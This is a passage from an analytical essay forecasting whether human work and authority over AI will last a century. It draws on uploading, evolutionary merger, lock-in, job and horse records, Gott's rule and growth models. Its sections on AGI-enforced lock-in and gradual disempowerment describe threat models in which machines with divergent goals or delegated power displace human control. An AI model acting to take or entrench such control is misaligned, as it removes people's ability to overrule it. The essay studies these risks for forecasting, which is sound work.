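Delegates are the most promising of these ideas because they give up little speed, but they make it harder to tell who holds authority. A citizen whose delegate negotiates thousands of agreements a day can review only a few of them, and may not understand those. If authority means being able to reject a machine's decisions and enforce the rejection, the citizen has authority over the delegate but perhaps not over the society that the delegates create. *Gradual Disempowerment* stresses that every AI system could follow its instructions while society as a whole drifted away from what people want.

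### Whether humans and machines will merge

People could also try to keep up with machines by becoming more like them. Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em*, which *Gradual Disempowerment* summarises, imagines an economy of *emulations*, software copies of human minds that work too fast for biological humans to compete. Competition then fills the economy with short-lived copies of a few extremely productive people. These workers have human memories but run on computers, so "human" and "machine" no longer describe separate groups.

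In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) thinks that people who want to match machines' speed and capacity will probably have to give up their biological brains entirely. One route is to freeze a brain, record its structure layer by layer and load the result into a computer. Another is to replace neurons one at a time with tiny devices, each of which has learned to imitate the neuron it replaces.

Chalmers uses the gradual route to argue that an upload would be conscious. If the devices reproduce every neuron's inputs and outputs exactly, the person's behaviour never changes. Consciousness must then vanish at a single step, fade over many steps or remain throughout. If it vanished at a single step, replacing one neuron, or part of one, would end it. If it faded, people would lose, say, all experience of colour but still insist that nothing had changed. Chalmers finds both possibilities implausible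 and concludes that consciousness would remain. Someone who believes that consciousness is essentially biological may accept that it would fade, and the argument fails if neurons do something that no computer can imitate.

A forecast depends more on what people come to believe than on whether Chalmers is right. He expects most people to accept partly uploaded friends and relatives as conscious, because they will behave as they always did. Courts would then have to deal with people at every stage between brain and computer. That alone would not end the division between humans and machines, because laws often draw a sharp line through a gradual change, as with the age of adulthood. A law could, for example, count anyone born to human parents as human for life, however much of their brain had been replaced.

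Copying is harder to accommodate. If a scan left the original brain intact, there would be two beings with the same memories. Chalmers finds it natural to say that the biological one keeps the house and the friends, while the digital one has some rights but not those. If so, it is hard to see why destroying the brain during the scan would make the digital one the same person. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, but he would hesitate to undergo one. A legislature would still have to decide whether an upload inherits the estate of the person who was scanned and whether each of a thousand copies gets a vote.

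Humans and AI might merge without surgery. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, Rainey and Hochberg (2025) ask whether growing interdependence could turn them into a single unit that natural selection acts on as a whole. The precedent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, is the ancient fusion of two microbes that gave rise to complex cells. One of the two became the mitochondrion, which supplies the cell with energy and can no longer live by itself. Many such transitions involved a loss of autonomy, according to a press release on the same research from the German science news service idw. People could be the part that loses autonomy, and the merger would then end human authority too.

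People who use AI today are a long way from this. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* explains that the combined systems would have to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation. Children don't inherit chatbots from their parents as they inherit genes. The combined systems would come closer to meeting these conditions if families handed down an AI tutor that shaped each generation, and families with better tutors had more descendants. But, as with the taste for human company, natural selection would probably be too slow to matter within a century.

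In *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024), Scott Alexander argues that merging with machines would not let humans keep up with them. Surgeons could implant guns in people's arms, but people prefer to carry them, and a calculator in the brain would be little better than one in the hand. A true merger would mean rewiring every part of the brain. Alexander argues that by the time anyone could do that, the human part would add nothing, as happened with mixed teams of people and computers in chess. Rich eccentrics who merged anyway would be only slightly closer to the machines than everyone else.

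This argument is persuasive about merging as a way to compete, but it doesn't address people who merge for other reasons. Patients already accept pacemakers and cochlear implants, and someone with dementia might welcome an artificial replacement for part of the brain even if it didn't make them more productive. Medicine and the wish to live longer could therefore blur the difference in kind between humans and machines even if competition never did. Alexander's point may also apply to Hanson's emulations, since software designed from scratch need not have the limits of a human mind and could eventually outcompete the emulations.

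If Alexander is right, humans and machines remain distinct, but people have no way to keep pace with machines. That makes the division of authority between them harder to defend.

### How AI could hold a boundary in place

Selection operates only while rivals compete. MacAskill argues that AI could end that competition and then preserve whatever arrangement was in place. MacAskill's essay draws on *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They say a feature of the world becomes locked in when notable uncertainty about its long-run form gives way to a much smaller set of likely outcomes. A locked-in society could therefore still change within narrow limits. *What is lock-in?* gives a stricter definition from Riedel, in which a single AGI-based decision-maker stands above all others and its values never change.

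A dominant power that wanted to preserve a constitution could train an AGI to understand it and pursue the goal of enforcing it. The power would build military and police machines that obey the constitution and consult this AGI in cases of doubt. Keeping copies of the AGI in many places would protect it against accidents and attacks. As the working versions learn and change, the power could reload the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution. Two rival powers could enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's machines well enough to verify their goals.

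Past arrangements have ended for several reasons, and AI might be able to remove each of them.

| What ends arrangements | How AI might prevent it | How the prevention could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Rulers die and successors differ | An unchanging AGI enforces the rules, or rulers live indefinitely | The original rules give no clear answer in new circumstances |
| Soldiers or citizens rebel | Loyal machines replace soldiers, and surveillance exposes plots | The machines' real goals differ from the intended ones |
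| New technology upsets the balance | AI predicts its effects, or there is little left to invent | Important discoveries continue for centuries |
| Outsiders attack or outgrow the regime | One power dominates, a treaty binds all, or defence is easy | A rival escapes inspection or finds a new way to attack |

A regime could secure lasting power in stages rather than all at once. MacAskill describes a world government that is secure for ten years and uses that time to secure itself for another 20, then 40, and so on. If each step had a 90% chance of success, ten steps would cover about 10,000 years, and all ten would succeed about a third of the time. This "lock-in escape velocity" requires each period of security to be long enough to prepare a longer one. Past dynasties also tried to use their power to extend it, but their rulers died and their armies could change sides.

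A locked-in human-AI boundary might consist of rules that only humans may vote, hold office or own land, and that nobody may upload a mind. Enforcers might not need force to keep AI systems within these rules. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI whose preferences someone has chosen, so their designers could make them content with the rules. The greater threat might come from people who no longer wanted the boundary, such as a dying person who wished to upload their mind or city residents who preferred an AI mayor.

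No design makes human authority both complete and permanent. An AGI that stopped people from giving their authority to machines would be overruling humans in order to protect human authority. People could no longer reject the machine's decision on the locked-in questions, so they would lack authority exactly where the division was most secure. A narrower rule would reduce the problem. For example, the AGI could prevent any AI system from taking power by force and leave everything else to human legislatures, but those legislatures could then give authority away by ordinary vote.

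Lock-in also depends on someone first gaining the power to impose it. MacAskill thinks a single dominant country or alliance is fairly likely after AGI, because AI that improves itself could turn a small lead into a decisive one. Whoever gained that lead might prefer to preserve their own rule or a government run by machines instead, so the technical possibility of a permanent boundary gives little reason to expect one. If competition has already moved most real decisions to machines before lock-in happens, lock-in would preserve that outcome.

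MacAskill estimates that this century will remove about a third of the variance (the spread of possible outcomes) in how good the future turns out to be. This is a judgement informed by the mechanisms above, and it covers far more than relations between humans and AI. Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, is more cautious about lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in*, he names it as one of the weakest parts of the series and calls the series' main treatment of the subject "pretty hand-wavy".

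### What leaders said in late 2026

Lock-in would require powerful people to want a boundary, and many said in November 2026 that they wanted one. UK Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for countries to agree that humans must always control AI. He plans to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on matters such as human oversight and independent checks (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*).

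The presidents of the United States and China also discussed AI that month. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that China, in its account, spoke of keeping AI "always under human control", while Donald Trump mentioned "joint guardrails" without giving details. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (2026) reports in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that no written statement from the talks included this agreement.

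AI companies disagreed more openly. Axios (2026) reported in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Alexandr Wang of Meta spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge. Anthropic said it trains its Claude models not to undermine human oversight. Newsweek (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will, and distinguished AI that governs society from AI that completes a task such as driving a car. Axios stood by its report.

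Amodei's distinction is clear for a single car but much less clear for a whole economy. A government could delegate traffic control, then tax assessment, then the drafting of budgets, and call each one a task. *Gradual Disempowerment* predicts this kind of transfer, in which nobody decides to give up control. The phrase "human control" is equally vague, because it could cover rubber-stamping.

Statements of intent are weak evidence about the next century mainly because leaders would probably make them whether or not human control was going to last. If there is a 90% chance of hearing such statements in a world where it lasts and an 80% chance in a world where it doesn't, a forecaster who began at 50% should move only to 53%. The century will also span about 25 US presidential terms, and the speakers will be gone long before it ends. And they made their promises while human control still required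 fairly little sacrifice. The argument from competition concerns what their successors will do when keeping control means giving up growth or military strength.

Commitments that require sacrifice would be better evidence. Governments that intended to abandon human control would be less likely to sign a treaty letting foreign inspectors examine their military AI, or to refuse to automate a profitable function while their rivals went ahead. Forecasters could also check whether officials ever reject their AI systems' recommendations, and whether those rejections take effect.

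## Past divisions of work and rules for estimating how long they last

Machines have been taking over work from people and animals for more than two centuries, leaving a record of which divisions of work lasted and what ended the others. Forecasters can apply statistical rules to this record to estimate the probability that human work or human authority will last. The estimate depends heavily on which past cases they treat as comparable.

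### Occupations and new kinds of work

*How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (Bessen, 2016) traced the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census to 2010. Only one, elevator operator, disappeared largely because of automation. Others disappeared because demand fell, as with boardinghouse keepers, or because new technology made them obsolete, as with telegraph operators. A Fox News summary of the research, *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, counts 32 of the first kind and five of the second. It adds that automatic elevators existed by 1900 but Americans took about 50 years to feel comfortable in them, so operators kept their jobs for decades after a machine could do the work.

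Bessen's explanation is that machines usually take over only part of an occupation. In the nineteenth century, machines came to do 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose. Output must have grown more than fiftyfold, which was possible because cloth had become so cheap. Cash machines made bank branches cheaper to run, and banks opened so many that the number of US tellers grew by 2% a year after 2000. The number of tellers has since fallen as customers have moved to online banking.

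This record concerns the economic boundary and is weaker evidence about AI than it looks. An occupation counts as surviving even if it has lost most of its workers. More importantly, nearly all the automation in those 60 years was partial. Automating 98% of a job can increase employment because people still have to do the other 2%, but automating all of it cannot. Bessen draws this distinction and accepts that AI might one day automate whole jobs.

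The historical record is a better guide to how quickly predictions of full automation come true. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, with machine learning experts, judged that existing technology could fully automate 37 occupations, including accountants and bank loan officers. Bessen found that none had been completely automated three years later.

Most of today's work is also fairly new. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 60% of US employment in 2018 was in specialities added since 1940. The Census Bureau keeps an index of about 30,000 job titles that people write on their forms, and adds a title once it is distinct and common enough. It added "airplane designer" in 1950, "mental-health counselor" in 1970 and "sommelier" in 2010. The paper compares successive editions of the index and estimates that new titles accounted for 74% of professional employment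 and 46% of production jobs.

These figures are approximate because the bureau doesn't count the workers under each title. If 40% of an occupation's titles were new, the researchers assumed that 40% of its jobs were too. They checked this method against detailed records from 1940 and found that employment in new titles rose with the proportion of new titles, but by less than one for one. Many of the new titles also describe new expertise in an old activity, such as fitting solar panels or caring for nails.

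If new job titles had spread at a steady rate, older kinds of work would have lost about 1.2% of their remaining share of employment each year, or half their share in 59 years. Paid work as a whole survived because people, unlike machines, could learn new specialities. People would lose that advantage under full automation.

The balance may have been shifting even before modern AI. Autor and colleagues used patents to separate inventions that replace workers' tasks from those that improve or extend what workers produce. Inventions that replace tasks reduced employment in the occupations they affected, and this effect seems to have grown stronger since 1980. The other inventions created jobs, but that effect does not seem to have strengthened, although the researchers warn that their measures are too rough for a firm conclusion.

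The labour share changed much less than the mix of occupations. Around 1960 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed its stability among the basic facts of economic growth. But slides for a 2025 lecture to the International Economic Association, IEA (2025), show that between 1980 and 2020 the labour share began to decline in important US sectors, including manufacturing, retail and wholesale. The national figure fell less because labour-intensive sectors grew relative to the rest of the economy.

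Suppose factories and services each produce half of output, with labour shares of 60% and 70%, making the national share 65%. If the factories' labour share falls to 40% while they shrink to a quarter of the economy, the national share only falls to 62.5%. The national share can therefore stay fairly steady while one sector loses much of its human work, as long as another sector still needs people. Full automation would leave no such sector, except perhaps the one producing human-intrinsic goods.

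### Horses and chess

In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to farm horses, whose role tractors first reduced and then eliminated. The United States had about 25 million horses and mules in the 1910s and about three million by 1960. Their numbers had grown several-fold during the nineteenth century even as railways spread, because horses complemented trains by carrying goods to and from stations. Tractors and lorries later took over the horses' work. Someone who studied horses in 1900 would have seen demand for them rise through a century of new machines.

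The comparison with horses concerns the economic boundary, and the usual objection is that people, unlike horses, can learn new jobs. Even if that stopped protecting them, people could still live on income from machines, choose to buy from one another and pass laws in their own favour, none of which horses could do. The comparison therefore best fits people who have no property and little political influence. Even horses kept a role in which people specifically wanted horses, and the United States again has several million, mostly for sport and leisure.

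Chess is relevant to authority as well as work, because it shows how long a human adviser remains useful to a stronger machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Kasparov then promoted a form of chess in which each player consulted a computer, and in 2005 two amateurs with three computers won an open tournament that included grandmasters. The partnership remained useful for about 20 years, but by the late 2010s chess programs were so strong that a human partner added little or nothing.

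Human chess has flourished all the same, and the largest chess website has more than 100 million registered members. But tournaments ban computer help because they exist to find the best human player, and few employers have a similar reason to exclude machines. Only a small fraction of players earn a living from the game. Chess is also unusual because everyone can see who won. In medicine or government it is much harder to tell whether a human adviser still improves decisions, so people might keep their roles long after they stop being useful, or lose them too soon.

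### Turning a record into an annual risk

With a constant hazard $h$, the chance of lasting $T$ years is, as before, $(1-h)^T$. To estimate the hazard from past cases, suppose that a fraction $f$ of them ended within $n$ years. Then

$$h = 1-(1-f)^{1/n}.$$

The table applies this formula to the occupations and the horses, treating each lost horse as a case that ended.

| Reference class | Record | Annual hazard | Chance of lasting a century |
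|---|---|---|---|
| Occupations, counting only losses to automation | 1 of 271 in 60 years | 0.006% | 99% |
| Occupations, counting all losses | 38 of 271 in 60 years | 0.25% | 78% |
| US horses and mules | 22 million of 25 million in about 45 years | 4.6% | Under 1% |

The same arithmetic in each row gives answers ranging from near certainty to almost no chance. The horse figure also depends on starting the count at the peak, because a count from 1850 would have shown no decline for 60 years.

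If a forecaster combines the classes, the result depends on the weights. Giving the horses 10% and the middle row 90% yields a 70% chance of lasting a century, while equal weights yield 39%. Choosing the weights is largely an unstated forecast about AI, because occupations are the better comparison if some tasks will always be left for people, and horses are closer if not. A clearer method is to state a probability of full automation and make separate forecasts for the case where it happens and the case where it doesn't.

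### Gott's rule

The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott proposed a rule for estimating how long something will last that needs only its present age, not comparable cases. Gott visited the Berlin Wall in 1969, when it was eight years old, and assumed that the timing of the visit was not special. There was then a 50% chance that the visit fell in the middle half of the wall's life. At the start of that middle half, the wall's future would be three times as long as its past, and at the end it would be a third as long. Gott therefore gave a 50% chance that the wall would last between about 2.7 and 24 more years, and it fell 20 years after the visit.

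Gott later adopted 95% as the usual scientific standard. If the observation falls in the middle 95% of the lifetime, the future is between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past. More generally, the chance that something will last at least $Y$ times its present age is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+Y}.$$

Gott (1993) applied the rule to humanity in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects*. If the species is 200,000 years old, the rule predicts that it will last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years.

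The table applies the same rule to several descriptions of the human-AI boundary. Written records of rations for workers go back about 5,000 years. Rules on human control of AI are about four years old if counted from 2022, when the United States formally committed to keep a human "in the loop" in decisions to use nuclear weapons. It is just as defensible to count from 2012, when the Pentagon issued a directive on human judgement over autonomous weapons, or from 1978, when a French law barred courts from judging a person's conduct on the basis of an automated profile.

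| What has lasted | Age in years | Further years, with 95% confidence | Chance of another century |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid human work | 5,000 | 128 to 195,000 | 98% |
| Wages as most people's living in industrial countries | 200 | 5 to 7,800 | 67% |
| Limits on automated judgement, from 1978 | 48 | 1.2 to 1,900 | 32% |
| Rules on autonomous weapons, from 2012 | 14 | 0.4 to 550 | 12% |
| Rules on human control of AI, from 2022 | 4 | 0.1 to 156 | 4% |

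The last three rows describe much the same boundary of authority, but its chance of lasting another century varies eightfold depending on which rule is counted as the first. A forecaster could also say that only humans have ever governed, which makes human authority at least 5,000 years old and gives it a 98% chance. The laws are recent because nobody needed them until machines could make decisions. This suggests that the boundary has come under pressure, which Gott's rule does not account for.

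This is an example of the *reference class problem*. As the logician John Venn observed in the nineteenth century, anything has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes, each of which may have its own base rate. Gott's formula does not specify which description to use.

### Why age alone may be a poor guide

Caves (2008) argues in *Predicting future duration from present age* that Gott's reasoning is valid only if the observer doesn't know the age of the thing observed. About half the dogs in a random group will be in the first half of their lives, but that doesn't mean a particular 12-year-old dog has an even chance of reaching 24. Someone who knows the dog's age should base the forecast on what people know about how long dogs live.

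In 1999 Caves, a physicist, offered to bet Gott $1,000 on each of six dogs over ten years old that it would not live to twice its current age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott declined, arguing that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the full list of 24. By 2008 all six had died, so Caves would have won every bet.

According to Caves, the rule is still the best available guess when no time scale, such as the normal lifespan of a dog, can be identified. An earlier paper under the same title, Caves (2000), shows that the rule amounts to a hazard, or rate of ending, of one divided by the present age. That is 0.02% a year for paid work and 25% a year for four-year-old rules on AI. Studying the pressures on jobs and on laws would not produce such different figures.

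Forecasts about AI do have identifiable time scales. Computing capacity has been doubling in months, governments change every few years, and factories take years to build. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, also assumes that the moment of observation is not special. That assumption is doubtful here, since people are asking in 2026 how long human work will last because AI has just become capable of so much of it.

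### The Lindy effect

A related idea, the *Lindy effect*, is that the longer some things have lasted, the longer they are likely to continue. A book that has been in print for 300 years will probably outlast one that has been in print for three. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, notes that writers use the name for several different claims. If the *median* remaining life always equals the present age, the result is Gott's formula, and the chance of lasting as long again is one half. If the *average* remaining life always equals the present age, that chance is a quarter, because a few extremely long lives raise the average. The two claims cannot both be true of the same set of things. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024) uses a more general version, in which the average remaining life is any fixed multiple of the present age.

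The effect could arise because things become sturdier with age, but Ord shows that it does not require this. Suppose that an arrangement has a constant hazard and nobody knows what it is. If every hazard from zero to $K$ is equally likely, the chance of lasting at least $t$ years is

$$S(t) = \frac{1-e^{-Kt}}{Kt}.$$

With $K$ at 2% a year, a new arrangement has a 43% chance of lasting a century. One that has already lasted a century has a 57% chance of lasting another, and one that has lasted a millennium has a 91% chance. The chance rises even if the arrangement itself hasn't changed, because most arrangements with high hazards have ended by then, so survival is evidence that the hazard was low all along.

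Uncertainty about the hazard therefore matters a great deal over long periods. If a forecaster thinks hazards of 1% and 0.1% a year are equally likely, the right method is to calculate the chance of survival under each and average the two, which gives about an 18% chance of lasting a millennium. Using the average hazard of 0.55% instead gives only 0.4%.

Ord finds that the effect persists even if the hazard rises in proportion to age, as long as the hazard's scale is uncertain enough. The effect fades if the hazard is known to be above some minimum, and it disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, as it does for people in old age. So if the threat to human work grows in step with AI capabilities that double at regular intervals, the 5,000-year history of paid work gives little reason to expect it to last.

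### Events that can undo a lasting state

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Tarsney (2020) uses a constant hazard to ask how far ahead present actions can have predictable effects. *Longtermism* is the view that what people ought to do depends mainly on effects in the far future. Tarsney imagines an action that slightly raises the chance of a desirable long-lasting state, such as the survival of civilisation. Random events may later end that state, or bring it about even if the action failed. After either kind of event, it no longer matters whether the action succeeded.

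If these events happen at a combined rate of $r$ a year, the chance that none has happened after $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$. The expected benefit of an action that raises the chance of the state by $p$ is then

$$p \int_0^{t_f} v(t)\,e^{-rt}\,dt,$$

where $v(t)$ is the yearly value of being in the state and $t_f$ is the latest date at which it could matter. If $v$ is constant and $t_f$ is far away, this is roughly $pv/r$. An event rate of 1% makes the state worth about 100 years of its benefits, and a rate of 0.1% makes it worth about 1,000.

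The same reasoning applies to the earlier example of human authority, in which humans had a 1% chance each year of losing authority and a 0.1% chance of regaining it, so $r$ is about 1.1%. After a century, humans have a 39% chance of holding authority if they began with it and a 6% chance if they didn't. After 500 years, the two chances differ by less than half a percentage point. If these rates are right, knowing who holds authority today helps predict whether humans will hold it in 2126, but is almost no help for 2526.

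Tarsney's results depend heavily on $r$. He compares spending $1 million on reducing the risk of human extinction with giving it to people in extreme poverty. If humanity eventually settles other star systems, reducing extinction risk does more good when $r$ is below about 0.018% a year, using cautious values for everything else. If humanity stays near Earth, the threshold is about 4,500 times lower. Tarsney thinks $r$ is probably below 1% a year but sees no clear reason to rule out a figure as low as $10^{-20}$.

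No record of past forecasts can narrow this range much. Tarsney knows of no data set of forecasts made more than a century ahead, and even the best test of forecasts about border changes covers only 25 years.

Assuming a constant rate is also more reasonable for Tarsney's purpose than for forecasts about AI. The model starts a thousand years from now, when today's dangers may have passed and nobody can say whether one century will be riskier than the next. For this century, forecasters have many reasons to expect the risks to human work and authority to change.

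### Hazards that change

Past hazards have changed, sometimes abruptly. In *Automation and Jobs*, Bessen examined two centuries of data on the US textile, steel and car industries. Automation at first increased employment because lower prices attracted so many more buyers. Once people had nearly all the cloth or cars they wanted, further automation reduced employment. A forecaster who estimated the hazard from the decades of growth would have missed this decline, just as one who studied working horses before the tractor would have missed their replacement.

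The table compares a constant hazard with two that change continuously.

| Annual hazard | Chance of lasting 30 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 0.1% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| Starts at 0.1% and doubles every 5 years | 63% | 0.06% | Practically zero |
| Starts at 2% and halves every 20 years | 69% | 62% | 57% |

The rising hazard might describe jobs that face ever more capable machines, and the falling one might describe human authority on the way to lock-in, where each secure decade makes the next one safer. The two hazards give similar chances that the arrangement lasts 30 years but very different chances that it lasts 50. With the falling hazard, the total risk over all future time is limited, which leaves a 56% chance that the arrangement never ends.

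Ten years without a collapse in human work would be almost no evidence about whether the hazard is constant or rising. An arrangement has a 99% chance of surviving its first ten years under the constant hazard and a 98% chance under the rising one.

Forecasters can do better if they track the causes of the hazard as well as whether the arrangement has survived. A vet learns more about an old dog by examining it than by knowing only its age. Caves argues that, in general, current information about how something is developing is usually more useful than a formula based on its past. For human work, the relevant signs include the number of tasks that still need people and how quickly that number is falling. For human authority, they include how often officials overrule machines and how much they lose by doing so.

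## Long economic series, market prices and early indicators

Economic data may show better than an arrangement's age whether the risk of its ending is rising or falling. Some researchers fit curves to thousands of years of economic output and extend them into the future. Others check whether the economic changes that full automation should bring have begun, or use bond prices to infer whether investors expect those changes. These methods mostly forecast growth, which is relevant to the future of human work because output could hardly keep growing by 30% a year while it depended on a human workforce that barely grows.

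### Curves fitted to thousands of years of output

In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) studied world output over two million years. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, so Hanson used population estimates for the distant past. A sequence of three growth modes (hunting, farming and industry) fit the series well. Each mode multiplied output by a few hundred and grew about a hundred times as fast as the one before.

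If the industrial economy doubles every 15 years, a mode a hundred times faster would double it every 55 days. The pattern also hints at when a new mode might begin, since growth of a few hundredfold is eight or nine doublings, which take 120 to 135 years at the industrial rate. Hanson concluded that the history "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days. Hanson's June 1998 online post, *Long-Run Growth Trends*, had instead suggested a doubling time between one month and four years, with the change coming within about 50 years.

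This evidence is weak because three modes provide only two transitions to generalise from. A sum of four exponentials also fits the series well, so the number of modes is also uncertain.

Roodman (2026), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, first circulated in 2020, models world output as one curve with random shocks instead of separate modes. The growth rate in the model depends on the level of output. Roodman fitted the model to world output since 10,000 BCE or earlier to test the common expectation that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less. According to *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, the fitted model gives a 50% chance that world output will be growing by at least 30% a year by 2043.

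Extended far enough, a curve of this kind reaches infinity at a finite date. A simplified version without shocks shows why:

$$\frac{dY}{dt} = g_0\left(\frac{Y}{Y_0}\right)^{b} Y, \qquad Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{(1 - b\,g_0\,t)^{1/b}}.$$

Here $Y$ is output, $Y_0$ is output today, $g_0$ is today's growth rate, and $b$ measures how strongly growth rises with output. Growth is steady if $b$ is zero, and each doubling takes less time than the last if $b$ is positive. With $g_0$ at 3% and $b$ at 0.5, the first doubling takes 19.5 years and each later one takes 71% as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into 67 years.

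No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must stop holding at some point before year 67. In this example, growth reaches 30% a year in year 60. If energy use rose in proportion to output, the economy would not need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth until about nine months before the date when output becomes infinite. The equation could therefore be right that growth will become explosive and fail only near the end, or it could fail much sooner.

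Roodman accepts that infinite output is implausible but does not think this alone discredits the approach. Adding natural resources to the model removes the infinity, and explosive growth can then turn into collapse. On this view, the long record is stronger evidence of instability than of any particular growth rate.

A bigger difficulty is that income per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, although world growth accelerated greatly over the past 10,000 (Davidson 2021, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*). Both facts make sense if more output used to support more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. That loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. Machines that could do research would restore it, because output can buy more chips. The long series is therefore most useful for forecasting what might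 happen if AI replaces researchers, and it contains almost no evidence about whether it will do so.

Shorter series can even suggest that growth is slowing. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that total factor productivity, the part of output not explained by the quantities of labour and capital, tends to rise by a constant amount each year rather than a constant percentage. Productivity that starts at 100 and gains 2 each year reaches 300 after a century, whereas productivity that grows by 2% a year reaches 724. A forecaster can therefore find acceleration, steady growth or a slowdown, depending on the series and the period.

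### Nordhaus's tests

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017), the economist William Nordhaus asked what the data should look like if an explosion in growth were on its way, rather than extending a curve. He defines the singularity as growth above 20% a year, which can happen if information capital, such as computers and software, is a good enough substitute for other inputs. In one simulation, growth explodes after about 70 years when labour is fixed, capital becomes 10% more productive each year, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25.

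Capital ends up with nearly all the income in this simulation, but wages also rise, growing by 200% a year in year 80. Labour's share of income can also vanish while wages rise in some of the models of Restrepo and of Korinek and Suh.

Nordhaus applied six tests to US data ending around 2015. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* has newer readings for 12 indicators, including versions of three of the tests. The last column of the table gives its ratings from July 2026.

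| Quantity | Expected before a singularity | Nordhaus's result | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Above 1 | Ambiguous, close to 1 | Dropped as hard to measure |
| Productivity growth | Rises | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Rises | Passed | Strong evidence |
| Capital relative to output | Rises ever faster | Failed | Dropped because it could move either way |
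| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises | Passed | Strong for software and research, mild for equipment |
| Unmeasured productivity gains | Appear as faster growth outside information technology | Failed | Dropped as hard to measure |

Only two of the six tests passed, and both implied a distant date. In the simulation, growth visibly takes off once capital receives about 80% of income. Nordhaus calculated that, on recent trends, capital's share would reach that level around 2100, give or take 20 years. Information capital would take more than a century to reach 80% of all capital.

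The Stanford lab rated two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. Electricity generation and real interest rates were among the mild ones. Growth in output, labour productivity and total factor productivity showed no break from the past, and the lab saw no decisive evidence overall.

The "strong" ratings are weaker evidence than they sound. The lab fits a trend to data up to 2019, then simulates what would have happened if the trend had gone flat in 2010. An indicator counts as strong evidence if it is above 95% of the simulated values. Capital's share was already rising before modern AI, so it could earn this rating just by continuing to rise. Comparing it with its earlier trend would give better evidence of whether AI had changed anything.

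Commentators disagree about whether productivity growth has already picked up. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Erik Brynjolfsson's view that US productivity growth roughly doubled in 2025 as firms began to benefit from earlier investment in AI. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* estimates that year's growth at about 1.9%, just below the long-run average of 2%. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares recent gains to those after the 2009 crisis, when labour fell faster than output. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5% a year.

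Even the optimistic reading is far below 20%. Productivity growth would also be a late sign, because in Nordhaus's simulation it rises sharply only after capital has most of the income. Forecasters would get earlier warning from what firms buy and who receives the income. Investment has surged. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and that forecasters expected roughly double that in 2026. These firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match, so they are betting heavily on AI. They may not be betting on full automation, though, because a firm could earn high profits from AI that left most work to people.

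### Why expecting AI should raise interest rates

Bond prices reflect the bets of many more investors. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that people save less if they expect to be much richer later, and also if they expect to be dead. Borrowers must then offer more to attract savings. Either expectation should therefore raise long-term *real* interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

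$$r = \rho + \frac{g}{\sigma}.$$

Here $r$ is the real interest rate and $g$ is the yearly growth of consumption per person. The term $\rho$ measures how much people discount the future for reasons other than growth, including the risk of dying, and $\sigma$ is the *elasticity of intertemporal substitution*, which measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change.

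Suppose $\rho$ is 1% and $\sigma$ is 1. Growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%, which is fairly normal for a rich country. Growth of 30% gives 31%, which would be unprecedented. If growth stayed at 1% but people came to expect a 5% yearly risk of extinction, $\rho$ would rise to 6% and the real rate to 7%. Economists usually put $\sigma$ between 0.2 and 2, and even at 2, growth of 30% would give a real rate of 16%.

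A long-term bond's yield reflects expectations over the bond's whole life. If everyone were sure that growth would jump from 1% to 30% 20 years from now, a 10-year bond would still yield 2%. A 30-year bond would yield the average of 20 years at 2% and 10 years at 31%, or 11.7%.

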